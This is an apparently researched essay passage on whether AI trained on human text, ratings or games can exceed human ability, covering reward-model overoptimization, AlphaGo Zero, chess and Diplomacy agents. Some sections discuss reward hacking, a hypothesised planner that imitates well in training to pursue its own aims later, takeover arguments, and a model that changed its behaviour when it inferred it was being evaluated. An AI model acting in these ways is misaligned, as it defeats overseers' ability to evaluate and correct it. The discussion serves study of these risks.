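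In 2023 Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had outdone people through better priors, and of no precise question that a model could answer by interpolation but no person could answer. More recent achievements are hard to attribute to imitation when developers also train their models with outcome rewards. His best evidence for better priors is research since the 1950s in which simple statistical formulas, fitted to data, predicted from a few cues better than people did. One could also object that astronomers' records are mostly evidence about the sky, so a system that learns a cycle from them is barely imitating the astronomers.

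### Recognising better work than one can produce

People can often tell that a summary is good without being able to write one as good. Cunningham attributes this to tacit knowledge, which people use when they judge but cannot put into words. In his model, a person judges finished work by accurate weights but has conscious access only to inaccurate ones, which she has to rely on when she writes. A system can learn the accurate weights from her judgements and then search for the work that scores highest. A piece of work with ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 possible versions, and a computer can score them all.

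Ratings can also improve on demonstrations by picking out a writer's best work. If the quality of a writer's drafts follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 drafts is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. A judge who can reliably recognise the best draft can train a system to write at that level, even if the judge could not have written any of the drafts.

In an early example from 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used ratings to train a model with 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to the posters' own about 65 per cent of the time, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Labellers gave the top score to 45 per cent of the model's summaries and 23 per cent of the human ones.

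Cunningham doubts the comparison is entirely fair. The labellers had explicit criteria for a good summary, but the Reddit authors had no particular reason to meet them. Stiennon and colleagues also did not collect high-quality demonstrations on a similar scale, because their labelling was already expensive. Some of the gain may therefore come from the Reddit authors' different aims rather than the labellers' tacit knowledge.

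The reward model did learn to recognise some important errors. When the researchers swapped the participants' roles in human-written summaries, much like the summary that reverses who sued whom, the larger reward model preferred the original 97 per cent of the time. But these summaries were easy for readers to check.

### Searching too hard for high scores

The same experiment showed that this kind of training can go too far, since labellers eventually liked the summaries less as the reward model's scores rose. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect more precisely. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of the human judge and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then had a language model write $n$ answers to each prompt, kept the answer that a smaller reward model scored highest,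 and scored that answer with the large reward model.

Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones, which grows as $n$ increases. The large model's score, measured from its starting level, followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ reflects the early improvement and $\beta$ how quickly the smaller reward model becomes misleading. The score peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted the results up to 60,000.

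With reinforcement learning, the curve also rose and then fell, but it had a different form. A penalty for moving away from the original model, like the one in the 2020 experiment, had much the same effect as stopping the training early. It did not improve the answers at a given distance from that model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their set-up.

Random error in the scores explains only part of the problem. Suppose a summary's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. A summary that scores two points above average would then be expected to be only one point better than average, because noise accounts for half of the expected advantage. Higher-scoring summaries would still be better on average, so searching harder would continue to help. For quality to fall, the reward model must have some other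 flaw, such as giving its highest scores to bad work. A reward model with a bias towards length would do this if the search turned up padded summaries.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence that developers allow. Developers should therefore let $K$ grow only as fast as $\log M$. By this rule, doubling the improvement from 1,000 comparisons would take $1{,}000^4$ of them, or a trillion.

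The theory assumes that comparisons give no information about answers nobody compared, but real reward models do generalise to such answers. The rule still fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons well, although growth in proportion to $\log M$ often fitted about equally well. These experiments, like those of Gao and colleagues, treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, so neither study measures the harm done by judges' own mistakes.

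### Errors that people share

Suppose 10 per cent of a system's reports are flawed and reviewers catch nine flaws in ten. If the developers keep only the approved reports, about 1 per cent of those will be flawed. This is a large improvement, but the reviewers missed every remaining flaw and may well miss them again. If the developers train the system on the approved reports, it may learn to produce more of the kind of flaws that reviewers miss.

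Bowkis and colleagues have this worry about hard-to-supervise tasks. They add that AI systems may make mistakes unlike those people make, and reviewers would not think to look for them. The weak-to-strong experiments showed that a system that learned from flawed labels need not copy every flaw, but developers cannot measure how many it has copied if they cannot recognise the flaws.

Asking several AI systems may not solve the problem, because their errors are also correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two language models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that this is more common among more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared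 with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

Correlated errors also make evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose ten studies each favour a conclusion by two to one. If they are independent, together they favour it by 1,024 to one. If they all depend on the same evidence and assumption, they may favour it by only two to one. Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of correlation: AI systems share training data and reward models, human reviewers share biases, and studies share methods and assumptions.

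They are most concerned about AI systems that do the research used to decide whether the next, more capable system is safe. Physicists eventually gave up the luminiferous aether because of later experiments and theories. But a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that direct training on human feedback is not enough for such tasks. One alternative is to train systems on related tasks that people can judge reliably and hope that the ability carries over, but developers would have trouble checking whether it had. Another is to break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make more easily. Some of these will still be hard, and existing methods for combining them do not account for correlated errors.

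## What is learned from the text of many different people

The people who mark summaries for a reward model all do the same job, whereas a base model learns from millions of writers with different purposes. Many of those writers were recording something, such as a chess game, a patient's symptoms or the day's news, rather than judging it. To predict what they wrote, a system has to predict what they were recording as well as how they would write about it.

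### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that a model trained on human text could become more intelligent than the people who wrote it, because a text can be much harder to predict than to write. He imagines a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer only has to pick two primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it to predict them, which nobody knows how to do quickly for very large primes.

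The loss reflects this difference. Suppose the writer picks two six-digit primes at random, from about 69,000. A predictor that gets no information from their product has a loss of about 16 bits on the first prime. A predictor that can factor the product has a loss of only 1 bit, because the only remaining uncertainty is which prime comes first. Either predictor can then find the second prime by division. So a predictor can keep reducing its log loss by improving well beyond the skill the writer needed.

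Yudkowsky finds the same thing in ordinary text. The results section of a scientific paper reports experimental outcomes that the researchers may not have been able to predict. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives a medical example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors writing case notes about a new disease that none of them understands record that a bat farmer has a cough and, later, a fever. To predict the later notes accurately from the earlier ones, a model has to learn something about the disease that the doctors don't know.

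*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities*, an earlier version of the argument, gives the example of chess games between copies of the program Stockfish. People posted the games online, but the program chose the moves, so a model could lower its loss by learning to play at a superhuman level. The essay suggests thinking of the internet as text written by the entire universe, with people as just the part that touches the keyboard.

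Yudkowsky extends the argument to text that comes entirely from people. Someone may spend an hour on a verse that a model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation for each token. Someone asked to make up random words can say anything, but the predictor has to guess which words they will say. A system that can predict a person's mistakes has information about them that the person lacks. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who plays the person, mistakes included, without being equally prone to error herself. He concludes that the task can require more than human intelligence, and that a system that learned it would probably not think as people do.

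The argument is weaker for fuzzy judgements than for case notes. Case notes record the effects of a disease, so a model that captures how the disease works predicts them better. But a "good" mark records a judge's opinion. A model that predicts marks better may contain far more information about judges than they have about themselves, but log loss still rewards it for repeating their mistakes. The model may be able to judge better than they do without ever showing it.

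### What a limited model learns first

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agrees that predicting text has no human ceiling but thinks Yudkowsky's reasoning is partly wrong. Yudkowsky had called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Kulveit replies that human brains also try to predict what they will sense, and that this task has no ceiling either. For example, a friend of his worked on the data that revealed the Higgs boson, and a brain could predict that data only by predicting the combined results of a very large number of particle collisions. Kulveit thinks neither task is clearly harder at realistic levels of performance, because people can't predict text as well as GPT-4 does, and it would fail at living as a person.

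Kulveit thinks it matters more how a system uses its limited resources. Factoring saves about 15 bits on each line of the list of primes, but if only one line of text in a billion comes from such a list, the average saving is about 15 billionths of a bit per line. The capacity of a model of limited size is better used on other things. Predicting somebody's random words is an even worse use of it, and Kulveit compares this to trying to predict lottery numbers.

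He also doubts that predicting errors is so different from making them. Predicting random slips would again be like predicting the lottery. The easiest way to predict systematic errors is often to run the process that produces them. Suppose a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one, and so gets 45 for 52 − 17. A system can predict this answer by following the same faulty rule, without working out that the correct answer is 35. Such a system would contain a small simulation of the pupil, but no hidden correct answer for anyone to extract.

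Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being human is not enough to solve the model's task. He was addressing people who think that a system trained to imitate human text has no reason to learn abilities that humans lack. Kulveit agreed that those people are wrong. Yudkowsky had also drawn a conclusion about whether a model would think like a person, which Kulveit expects to depend on how the model is built and what limits it faces. The model might predict people by thinking as they do or in some very different way.

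In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander describes a very different method, which researchers at Anthropic found when they studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model represents its position in the line along a curve that winds through a six-dimensional space, and it rotates such curves to compare the position with the line's length. Alexander argues that the training task doesn't determine what a system's thoughts look like. He compares this to evolution, which selected people for reproduction, though they don't think about reproduction when they do sums. He suspects that human brains use equally strange methods at this level, so the example doesn't show that a model also reasons strangely about lawsuits or people.

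Like Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano expects a sufficiently good predictor to be much more intelligent than people and to think very differently. But he objects that we can't infer much about a system from the difficulty of a task it is nowhere near performing perfectly. In his example, two people play rock, paper, scissors, and one of them sees an encrypted version of the other's move in advance. Playing perfectly means breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player who ignores the encrypted move still wins a third of the games, which takes no great intelligence.

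### Optimising to imitate, or imitating people who optimise

Christiano thinks the loss alone leaves open the important question of how a model's imitation relates to its optimisation (its search for whatever best achieves some goal). A model may optimise in order to imitate, solving problems because the solutions help it predict what people will write. Or it may be able to optimise because it has learned to copy the steps people take when they solve problems, and those steps lead it to correct answers for the same reason that they work for people.

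To tell the two apart, Christiano suggested having a model predict the outcome of a news story both directly and by predicting what a person would write while reasoning about it step by step. If the second method gives better answers, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. He expected each method to have some advantages, since a model also picks up tacit knowledge about news stories that no person has.

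The distinction affects how capable an imitating model can become. A model that copies human steps can still be superhuman, for instance by working much faster than people or by imitating people who have better tools. But it will probably struggle where nobody has written down any useful steps. A model that optimises in order to predict does not depend on human methods in this way, and its abilities may be hard to guess from the text it produces.

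Christiano thought the language models of the time clearly depended on imitation. It was much easier to get them to solve a problem by having them imitate a person solving it than by writing a text whose next word depended on the solution. He expected this to change eventually, and counted each stronger model that still worked this way as weak evidence that the change would come later. Today's models are harder to use as evidence because developers also train them with outcome rewards.

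Another researcher argued that the change might come earlier, because a complete description of a human brain is very long. A learner that favours short explanations might instead end up with a capable reasoner that works out what people are like from its other knowledge, such as how they evolved. One critic replied that such a reasoner may be short to describe but would take a lot of computation to run, and a network can do only a limited amount per token. The same trade-off between length and computing time arose for the reporter in the diamond vault.

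### Five guesses about what the model contains

Yudkowsky's actress can stop acting whenever she likes, but whether a model can do the equivalent depends on how it organises what it has learned from many writers. Chris van Merwijk, an AI safety researcher, proposed one hypothesis about this and then listed others with his colleague Joar Skalse. They had spent less than an hour on the list and expected each hypothesis to be wrong as stated. Still, the hypotheses imply different results from fine-tuning, which is further training on a relatively small amount of data.

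A model might be trained on text by lawyers, who correctly write that the landlord sued the tenant, and by lay readers, who often write that the tenant sued the landlord. Given the beginning of a lay reader's post, the model predicts the reversed version. The hypotheses differ on what happens inside the model when it does this.

The model may learn a separate routine for each sort of person. It would identify what sort of person is writing and run the matching routine, which could not use information stored in the others. On an unfamiliar prompt, it would blend several writers and still sound like a typical human. Fine-tuning could produce a slightly different person but not much more. If researchers taught the model a fact in one writer's style and it never used the fact in another's, that would support this hypothesis. Shared representations count against it. Sofroniew and colleagues found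 that Claude represents emotions in the same way for users, assistants and invented characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report in *The Persona Selection Model* that models also use the same internal representations for the chatbot's own character as for other characters in their training text.

Alternatively, the model may place writers in a space of possible minds. It estimates the current writer's position, which determines what knowledge and abilities the model uses. At a lay reader's position, it doesn't use its legal knowledge. Van Merwijk and Skalse think fine-tuning could not easily make this model superhuman, because every position suppresses some abilities.

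Some strange fine-tuning results fit the idea of such a space. Marks and colleagues describe a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and then also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the nineteenth century. Another model, trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, began to express a desire to harm people. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that training on an answer makes the model more like the sort of character who would give it. They propose that a base model learns many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them.

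These results show that traits change together, as one would expect if the model moves from one position to another. They don't show that the model that gave 38 as the number of states had lost access to the right number. To test that, researchers could fine-tune the model on a few modern facts written in an old-fashioned style. If the hypothesis is right, the model would either lose the style or have to learn the other modern facts one by one. If the other facts all came back at once and the style didn't change, the knowledge was not tied to the position.

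Van Merwijk originally proposed that the model learns a superhuman reasoner and a set of limits on it. He adapted this from a speculation that very large networks store a simple pattern and a list of exceptions to it. In his version, the simple pattern is one idealised reasoner with everybody's knowledge, and the exceptions are the ignorance and biases of particular groups. The model would work out that the landlord sued, then apply a correction for lay readers. Fine-tuning could remove such corrections quickly, and very unusual prompts might avoid them altogether.

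This proposal predicts that the correct answer is in the model even when it writes the wrong one, and that a little training on lawsuits would also remove errors in other fields. One commenter noted that such a model should be most intelligent partway through training, when it has learned the reasoner but not yet the exceptions. Nobody seems to have found this in base models, but something similar happened in Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments, where the student models were often most accurate before the end of training.

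The last two hypotheses are about how a model reasons about writers. In one, the model uses superhuman knowledge of the world to infer what a writer knows, believes and feels. It can then handle writers whose combination of traits never appeared in its training text. Van Merwijk and Skalse imagine a Zen Buddhist supporter of Donald Trump when all the Trump supporters in the training text are Christian. Fine-tuning could get this model to write as if the writer knew everything and were perfectly rational, and the model would have the knowledge to do so.

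In the other case, the model thinks about law or history with the same mental tools that people use, but better, and separately considers who is writing. It is like a very able novelist who knows that the landlord sued and that her character would get it wrong. Van Merwijk and Skalse expected fine-tuning to unlock about as much here as in the previous case. Researchers could hardly tell the two cases apart from behaviour alone, so they would have to look inside the model to see whether its methods for thinking about the subject itself resemble human ones.

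Both hypotheses gain support if a model does better when its prompt describes a writer more capable than any it has read. Harris and colleagues found a modest effect of this sort with prompts describing an ideal judge. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities* imagined a model writing a valid proof of an unproved theorem because the prompt said a thoroughly verified proof would follow. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) gives a reason to doubt such prompts. A person who writes a story about a superintelligence cannot supply a plan that would really take over the world, so an accurate imitation of the story won't contain one either. By the same reasoning, the text most likely to follow the announcement of a proof may be a human's best attempt to write something that sounds like one.

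### Whether pooled knowledge can stay locked away

The writer and researcher Gwern Branwen argued that some version of van Merwijk's original proposal has to be true, at least for factual knowledge and programming. A large model has memorised more of Wikipedia than any person has, and it knows more programming languages. Each prompt may bring out only what one kind of person knows, but different prompts together bring out more than any individual knows. Anyone who denies that the whole pool can be used would have to claim that no prompt or further training could ever bring out more than a human-sized portion at once. Gwern found this very implausible and thought the real question was how far a given model can go, which people can only find out by measuring it.

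Van Merwijk didn't think the claim was so remarkable. He accepted that a set of prompts could bring out all the knowledge, but doubted that a single prompt could, because some facts might be accessible only when the text seems to come from, say, an American gun-rights activist. This limit would matter for any problem that requires both the activist's knowledge and a physician's.

A recent experiment supports Gwern on stored text. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Expand on Summaries Unearths Pretraining Texts* describes fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o to expand paragraph summaries into full paragraphs in the author's style. Given summaries from books outside the fine-tuning data, the models reproduced up to 90 per cent of the original paragraphs. Earlier training had taught the models not to recite such passages but had not erased them.

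This is an easy case for Gwern, though, because reciting a passage requires only one source. Van Merwijk's worry is closer to the result from Abreu and colleagues, whose small model usually failed to combine two experts' facts unless it wrote down the intermediate step. The model could use much of the knowledge, but not all at once. Larger models may combine facts more easily.

### Planning inside an imitator

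If people plan, a good imitator of people may need to plan too. Several AI safety researchers have worried that this planning could acquire aims of its own. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter reject six arguments that an advanced imitator would probably cause human extinction. Their general reply is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be imitating people very poorly. One critic objected that nobody knows what a person would do with such power, because nobody has had it. The critic still thought imitation was probably safe, but only because it is unlikely to produce such power.

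In two of the six arguments, Yudkowsky claims that good imitation requires planning. He argues in the earlier one that a system sometimes has to decide what to think about in order to predict accurately. Those decisions serve the goal of accurate prediction, and most goals are easier to achieve with control over the world. A part of the system that directs its attention would therefore seek control.

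Cohen and Hutter suppose that such a part exists and ask what it would believe about the effects of its choices. It could believe that they affect only the computation that leads up to the next prediction, or that they also affect the outside world through the computer it runs on. Both beliefs fit everything that has happened so far, because the computation has never visibly affected the world before it finished. But the second belief also needs an account of how each possible choice would change the world, so a learner that favours simple explanations should settle on the first. A planner that holds the first belief has no reason to try to control anything in the outside world.

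Cohen and Hutter argue that even if a system must know a lot about the Earth, including the computers on it, to predict people, this knowledge covers only what the system actually does. To plan, it also has to consider what would happen if it did something else, and it cannot work out which events its own choices control just from knowing how the Earth works.

Yudkowsky later argued that a system that can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must contain that ability itself. Cohen and Hutter accept this but point out that the simulated reasoning has to resemble human reasoning, which is "a bit lazy" and doesn't try to use every resource in reach. They add that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. If the system simulates someone planning to manufacture computers by sending emails, the simulation may produce the emails, but no computers will be made unless something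 sends those emails.

Cohen and Hutter adapt a third argument from Hubinger and colleagues (2019), about a planner that imitates people well during training only so that it can pursue its own aims later. They reply that the only useful thing such a planner does during training is approve the output of the part that does the imitating. Something much simpler could do that, so they argue that training should gradually replace the planner. They admit that this reply depends on how the network is built and is not conclusive.

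The weakest step may be the assumption that a system has no reason to connect its outputs with the outside world. Human text now contains a good deal about AI models and how developers train them. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a version of the model Llama Nemotron on documents that described it as adding a certain kind of note to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added these notes when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. It had applied a written description of itself to its own behaviour, although this required no planning and is very different from wanting to control anything.

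Cohen and Hutter's argument also applies only to systems trained to imitate. They contrast these with systems trained to achieve long-term goals as competently as possible, which they consider much more dangerous.

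## Whether surpassing humans requires modelling them

A system trained to achieve a goal does not have to copy anyone. Whether it still has to model people depends on what counts as success. In Go, the rules determine who wins, whatever anyone thinks of the moves. If the system shares a kitchen with a person, the number of meals they make depends on what the person does. Whether a joke is funny depends entirely on its audience, so people's judgement determines the right answer rather than just being evidence of it.

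### Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, is the classic case of superhuman skill learned without human examples. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned to predict experts' moves. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained that they wanted to skip this step because human knowledge can be costly or unreliable, and for some problems does not exist.

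Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the method. A network looks at a position and gives each move $a$ a probability $p_a$, along with an estimate $v$ of who will win. The program then runs 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by the network, and this search produces a better set of move probabilities $\pi_a$. After the program has played whole games against itself in this way, training adjusts the network to reduce

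$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. (A further small term discourages large weights.)

The second part of this formula is log loss, so AlphaGo Zero's network also learns by imitation. But it imitates its own search, which plays much better than the network alone, and a better network makes the next round of search better. Starting from random moves, the program played 4.9 million games in three days. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

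Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in a collection of human games. They measured how often each network's top-ranked move matched the move a professional had played.

| Network | Professional moves predicted (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3 |
| Self-taught for 3 days | 49.0 |
| Larger network, self-taught for 40 days | 51.3 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of training. It is less clear which was better at predicting the winners of professional games. According to the paper's text, the human-trained network was better, but in its table the self-taught network has the lower error (0.177 against 0.207).

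A network with no human data could predict half of professionals' moves because it was trained to find good moves, professionals look for them too, and many positions offer only a few. Both sets of moves depend on the game, so they often match, just as a program that only checks summaries for accuracy will often agree with human judges. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that they had not known.

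Silver and colleagues warn that human data may impose a ceiling on a system's performance. If it does, that ceiling can be above human level when the system also learns from its own games. AlphaGo Master used nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero, but with human data and hand-designed inputs. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, then lost to AlphaGo Zero 89–11. The human data may have held AlphaGo Master back, but the hand-designed inputs could also explain some of the difference.

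### Chess models that predict people

Chess researchers have asked the opposite question, whether a superhuman program can predict the moves people will play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested this on nine sets of 10,000 online games, each with players in a different rating range. Stockfish matched at most 41.1 per cent of human moves. Leela, an open-source program that learns much as AlphaGo Zero did, matched up to 46.0 per cent. The researchers then trained networks like Leela's, called Maia, on human games instead of self-play, and these matched up to 52.9 per cent.

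Limiting how far ahead Stockfish could look made it easier to beat but did not make its play more human. The strongest versions were still the best at predicting the moves of players at almost every level. By contrast, each Maia network was best at predicting players rated close to those it had learned from. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting blunders.

Search is essential to AlphaGo Zero's strength, but adding it to Maia lowered the accuracy of its predictions of human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. Not every kind of search has this effect. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that Allie, a later model of human play, matched 55.9 per cent of human moves with a specially adapted search and 55.7 per cent without it.

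The successors to Maia show that the same kind of network can be used to predict people or to beat them. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with a single model, trained on 169 million games, that takes the players' ratings as an input. Monroe and colleagues then trained a new architecture for both purposes. One version, Maia-3, predicted 57.1 per cent of human moves, while the version used in Leela added more than 100 rating points and helped the program beat Stockfish in major tournaments. The network learned to do different things depending on whose moves it was trained to predict. *Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate current predictor of human chess moves and mentions a similar network for Go.

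These models predict people without much explicit psychology. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) notes that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind a player's decisions. A player's rating is a single number, much like a judge's strictness, but Maia-2 is given the rating and does not have to infer it.

Chess also lets researchers test whether a model that imitates weak players still has the knowledge to play well. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when given a low rating but finds the best move when given a high one. They trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the model's internal activity. The probes were about 96 per cent accurate at every rating. On its own, this is weak evidence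 that the model still has the knowledge to play well at low ratings, because each concept is a fact about the board, which the model receives as input.

A second experiment by Jiao and colleagues is more persuasive. They retrained only Maia-2's final layer, which turns its internal activity into a choice of move. On new positions, the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. Most of the improvement remained when they trained the layer only on internal activity produced at the highest rating. So the model's internal activity contained most of the information needed to find the right move even when it predicted the wrong one, as van Merwijk's picture of a capable reasoner with added limits would suggest. But the researchers chose positions that Maia-2 could already solve at high ratings, and it had learned from strong players as well as weak ones, so the experiment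 does not show an ability beyond that of the people in its data.

### Cooking with a partner

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a perfect strategy guarantees a minimum result, and an opponent's mistakes can only improve on it. A Go program can therefore ignore how people actually play. There is no such guarantee when both players share the same reward. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the program's choice would earn 3 points against a perfect opponent, but it earns 7 because the human errs. In the cooperative game, its choice would earn 8 points with a perfect partner, but it earns 1 because the human errs.

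The researchers tested the idea in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it. They used five kitchen layouts. Some agents learned by playing with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents. The researchers also recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each kitchen and used half of the data to train a small network to imitate a human player. They then trained another agent, by trial and reward, to score as high as possible with this imitator as its partner.

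The researchers first paired each agent with a stand-in for a person, a second imitator trained on the other half of the data. The self-play agents were excellent with their own copies but did much worse with this partner. The agent that had practised with a human model did much better than they did, and an agent that only imitated people tended to fall in between.

Next, 60 people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model did best in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. In some cases, it and its human partner outscored pairs of people. Carroll and colleagues saw rigid habits in the self-play agents. In one kitchen with two pots, these agents used only the top one, and would wait there for soup while their human partner filled the other.

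A very crude human model was enough for this. The imitator had two layers of 64 units and sometimes got stuck walking into its partner, so the researchers made it move at random when that happened. They acknowledged that practising with the imitator may have helped only because it behaved more erratically than a self-play agent and so exposed the other agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because agents trained with a population of others should have had the same advantage and did not.

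Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, made this explanation much more plausible. They trained 32 self-play agents separately and saved untrained, half-trained and fully trained versions of each. They then trained a new agent to play with all 96. In a study with 114 people, the new agent delivered more soup with human partners than any other agent tested, including one trained with a human model, and people preferred playing with it.

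Training with incompetent partners was essential. When Strouse and colleagues left out the untrained and half-trained partners, the agent's average deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7. People stood still much more than skilled agents do, and an agent trained only with skilled partners was not prepared for that.

The human model in this comparison was not very good, since it had learned from half the data in five recorded games per kitchen. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) also found that such models fail to cover the range of what people do in Overcooked. Strouse and colleagues suggest that combining human data with varied partners might work best. But Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, traced most failures with new partners to situations the agents had never encountered in training, and concluded that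 the original game is not a suitable test of coordination with strangers. An agent can still learn to cook with people by training with artificial partners, as long as those partners are varied and clumsy enough.

### Conventions in Diplomacy

Variety is less likely to be enough when success depends on conventions that people happen to share. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players form alliances and reveal their moves at the same time. Players need support from others to do well, and whether an offer of support makes sense depends on how the others usually play.

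In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues at Facebook used only self-play to train agents for Diplomacy without messages. With two players, the method reached superhuman strength. With seven, it produced an agent whose way of playing was incompatible with that of agents first trained on human games. The researchers took this as evidence that Diplomacy has several stable ways of playing, and that self-play may settle on one that people don't use.

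Their next method combined imitation with search. It starts with a network that predicts the probability $\tau(a)$ that a person would make move $a$, estimates the move's expected score $Q(a)$, and chooses moves with probability

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how closely the agent keeps to human play. Suppose people choose move A 90 per cent of the time and move B 10 per cent, but B is worth 0.1 more. The agent chooses B 23 per cent of the time if $\lambda$ is 0.1, and 94 per cent of the time if $\lambda$ is 0.02. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Two agents trained with this method had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games.

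*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) describes Cicero, a Meta system that played the full game, including private messages in English. Cicero predicted each player's moves partly from what that player had written, planned its own moves in response, and wrote messages with a language model trained on human games. Over 40 games in an online league, it averaged 25.8 per cent of the available points, compared with 12.4 per cent for its human opponents, and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than once.

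These agents did better than most people by using information about people, and they probably could not have done so without it in a game like this. But most of that information consisted of predicted moves and messages. Cicero comes closest to a structured psychological model, because it uses what a player has said to revise its prediction of what that player will do, but it does not need separate accounts of the player's beliefs, aims and typical errors.

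### Language models trained on outcomes

DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from checked answers much as AlphaGo Zero learned from wins. But AlphaGo Zero's network started with random weights, whereas R1-Zero started as a base model that had already learned from an enormous amount of human text, so humans still influenced R1-Zero even though its later training used no human judges.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes the human-written problems as well. One language model both sets programming puzzles and solves them. A puzzle might give a program and its input and ask for the output, or give the output and ask for an input that would produce it. A computer runs the code to check the answer. The model earns a reward for solving a puzzle, and also for setting one, which is

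$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0,\\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the share of its attempts that succeed. It therefore earns most for puzzles that it can solve only occasionally. Although it practised only on code, one model with 7 billion parameters improved by an average of 15.2 percentage points on mathematics tests. It too had started as a model trained on human text and code.

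Researchers disagree about whether outcome rewards teach such models anything new or only bring out what imitation had already put there. A common test allows a model $k$ attempts at each problem and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time. After training, it solves one of them 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5 to 45 per cent, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from almost 100 per cent to 50.

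In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. The trained models did better than the base models when given few attempts, but worse when given many. They concluded that the training made successful lines of reasoning more frequent without adding new ones. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides more striking evidence for this view. Rewarding one mathematics model at random raised its score on a standard test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards cannot teach mathematics, so most of the gain must have come from abilities the model already had. However, the effect did not carry over to several other model families.

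By contrast, in *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer than usual, and it learned to solve some problems that the base model failed on no matter how many attempts it had. A base model given hundreds of attempts can also reach a short numerical answer through faulty reasoning, which makes it look more capable than it is.

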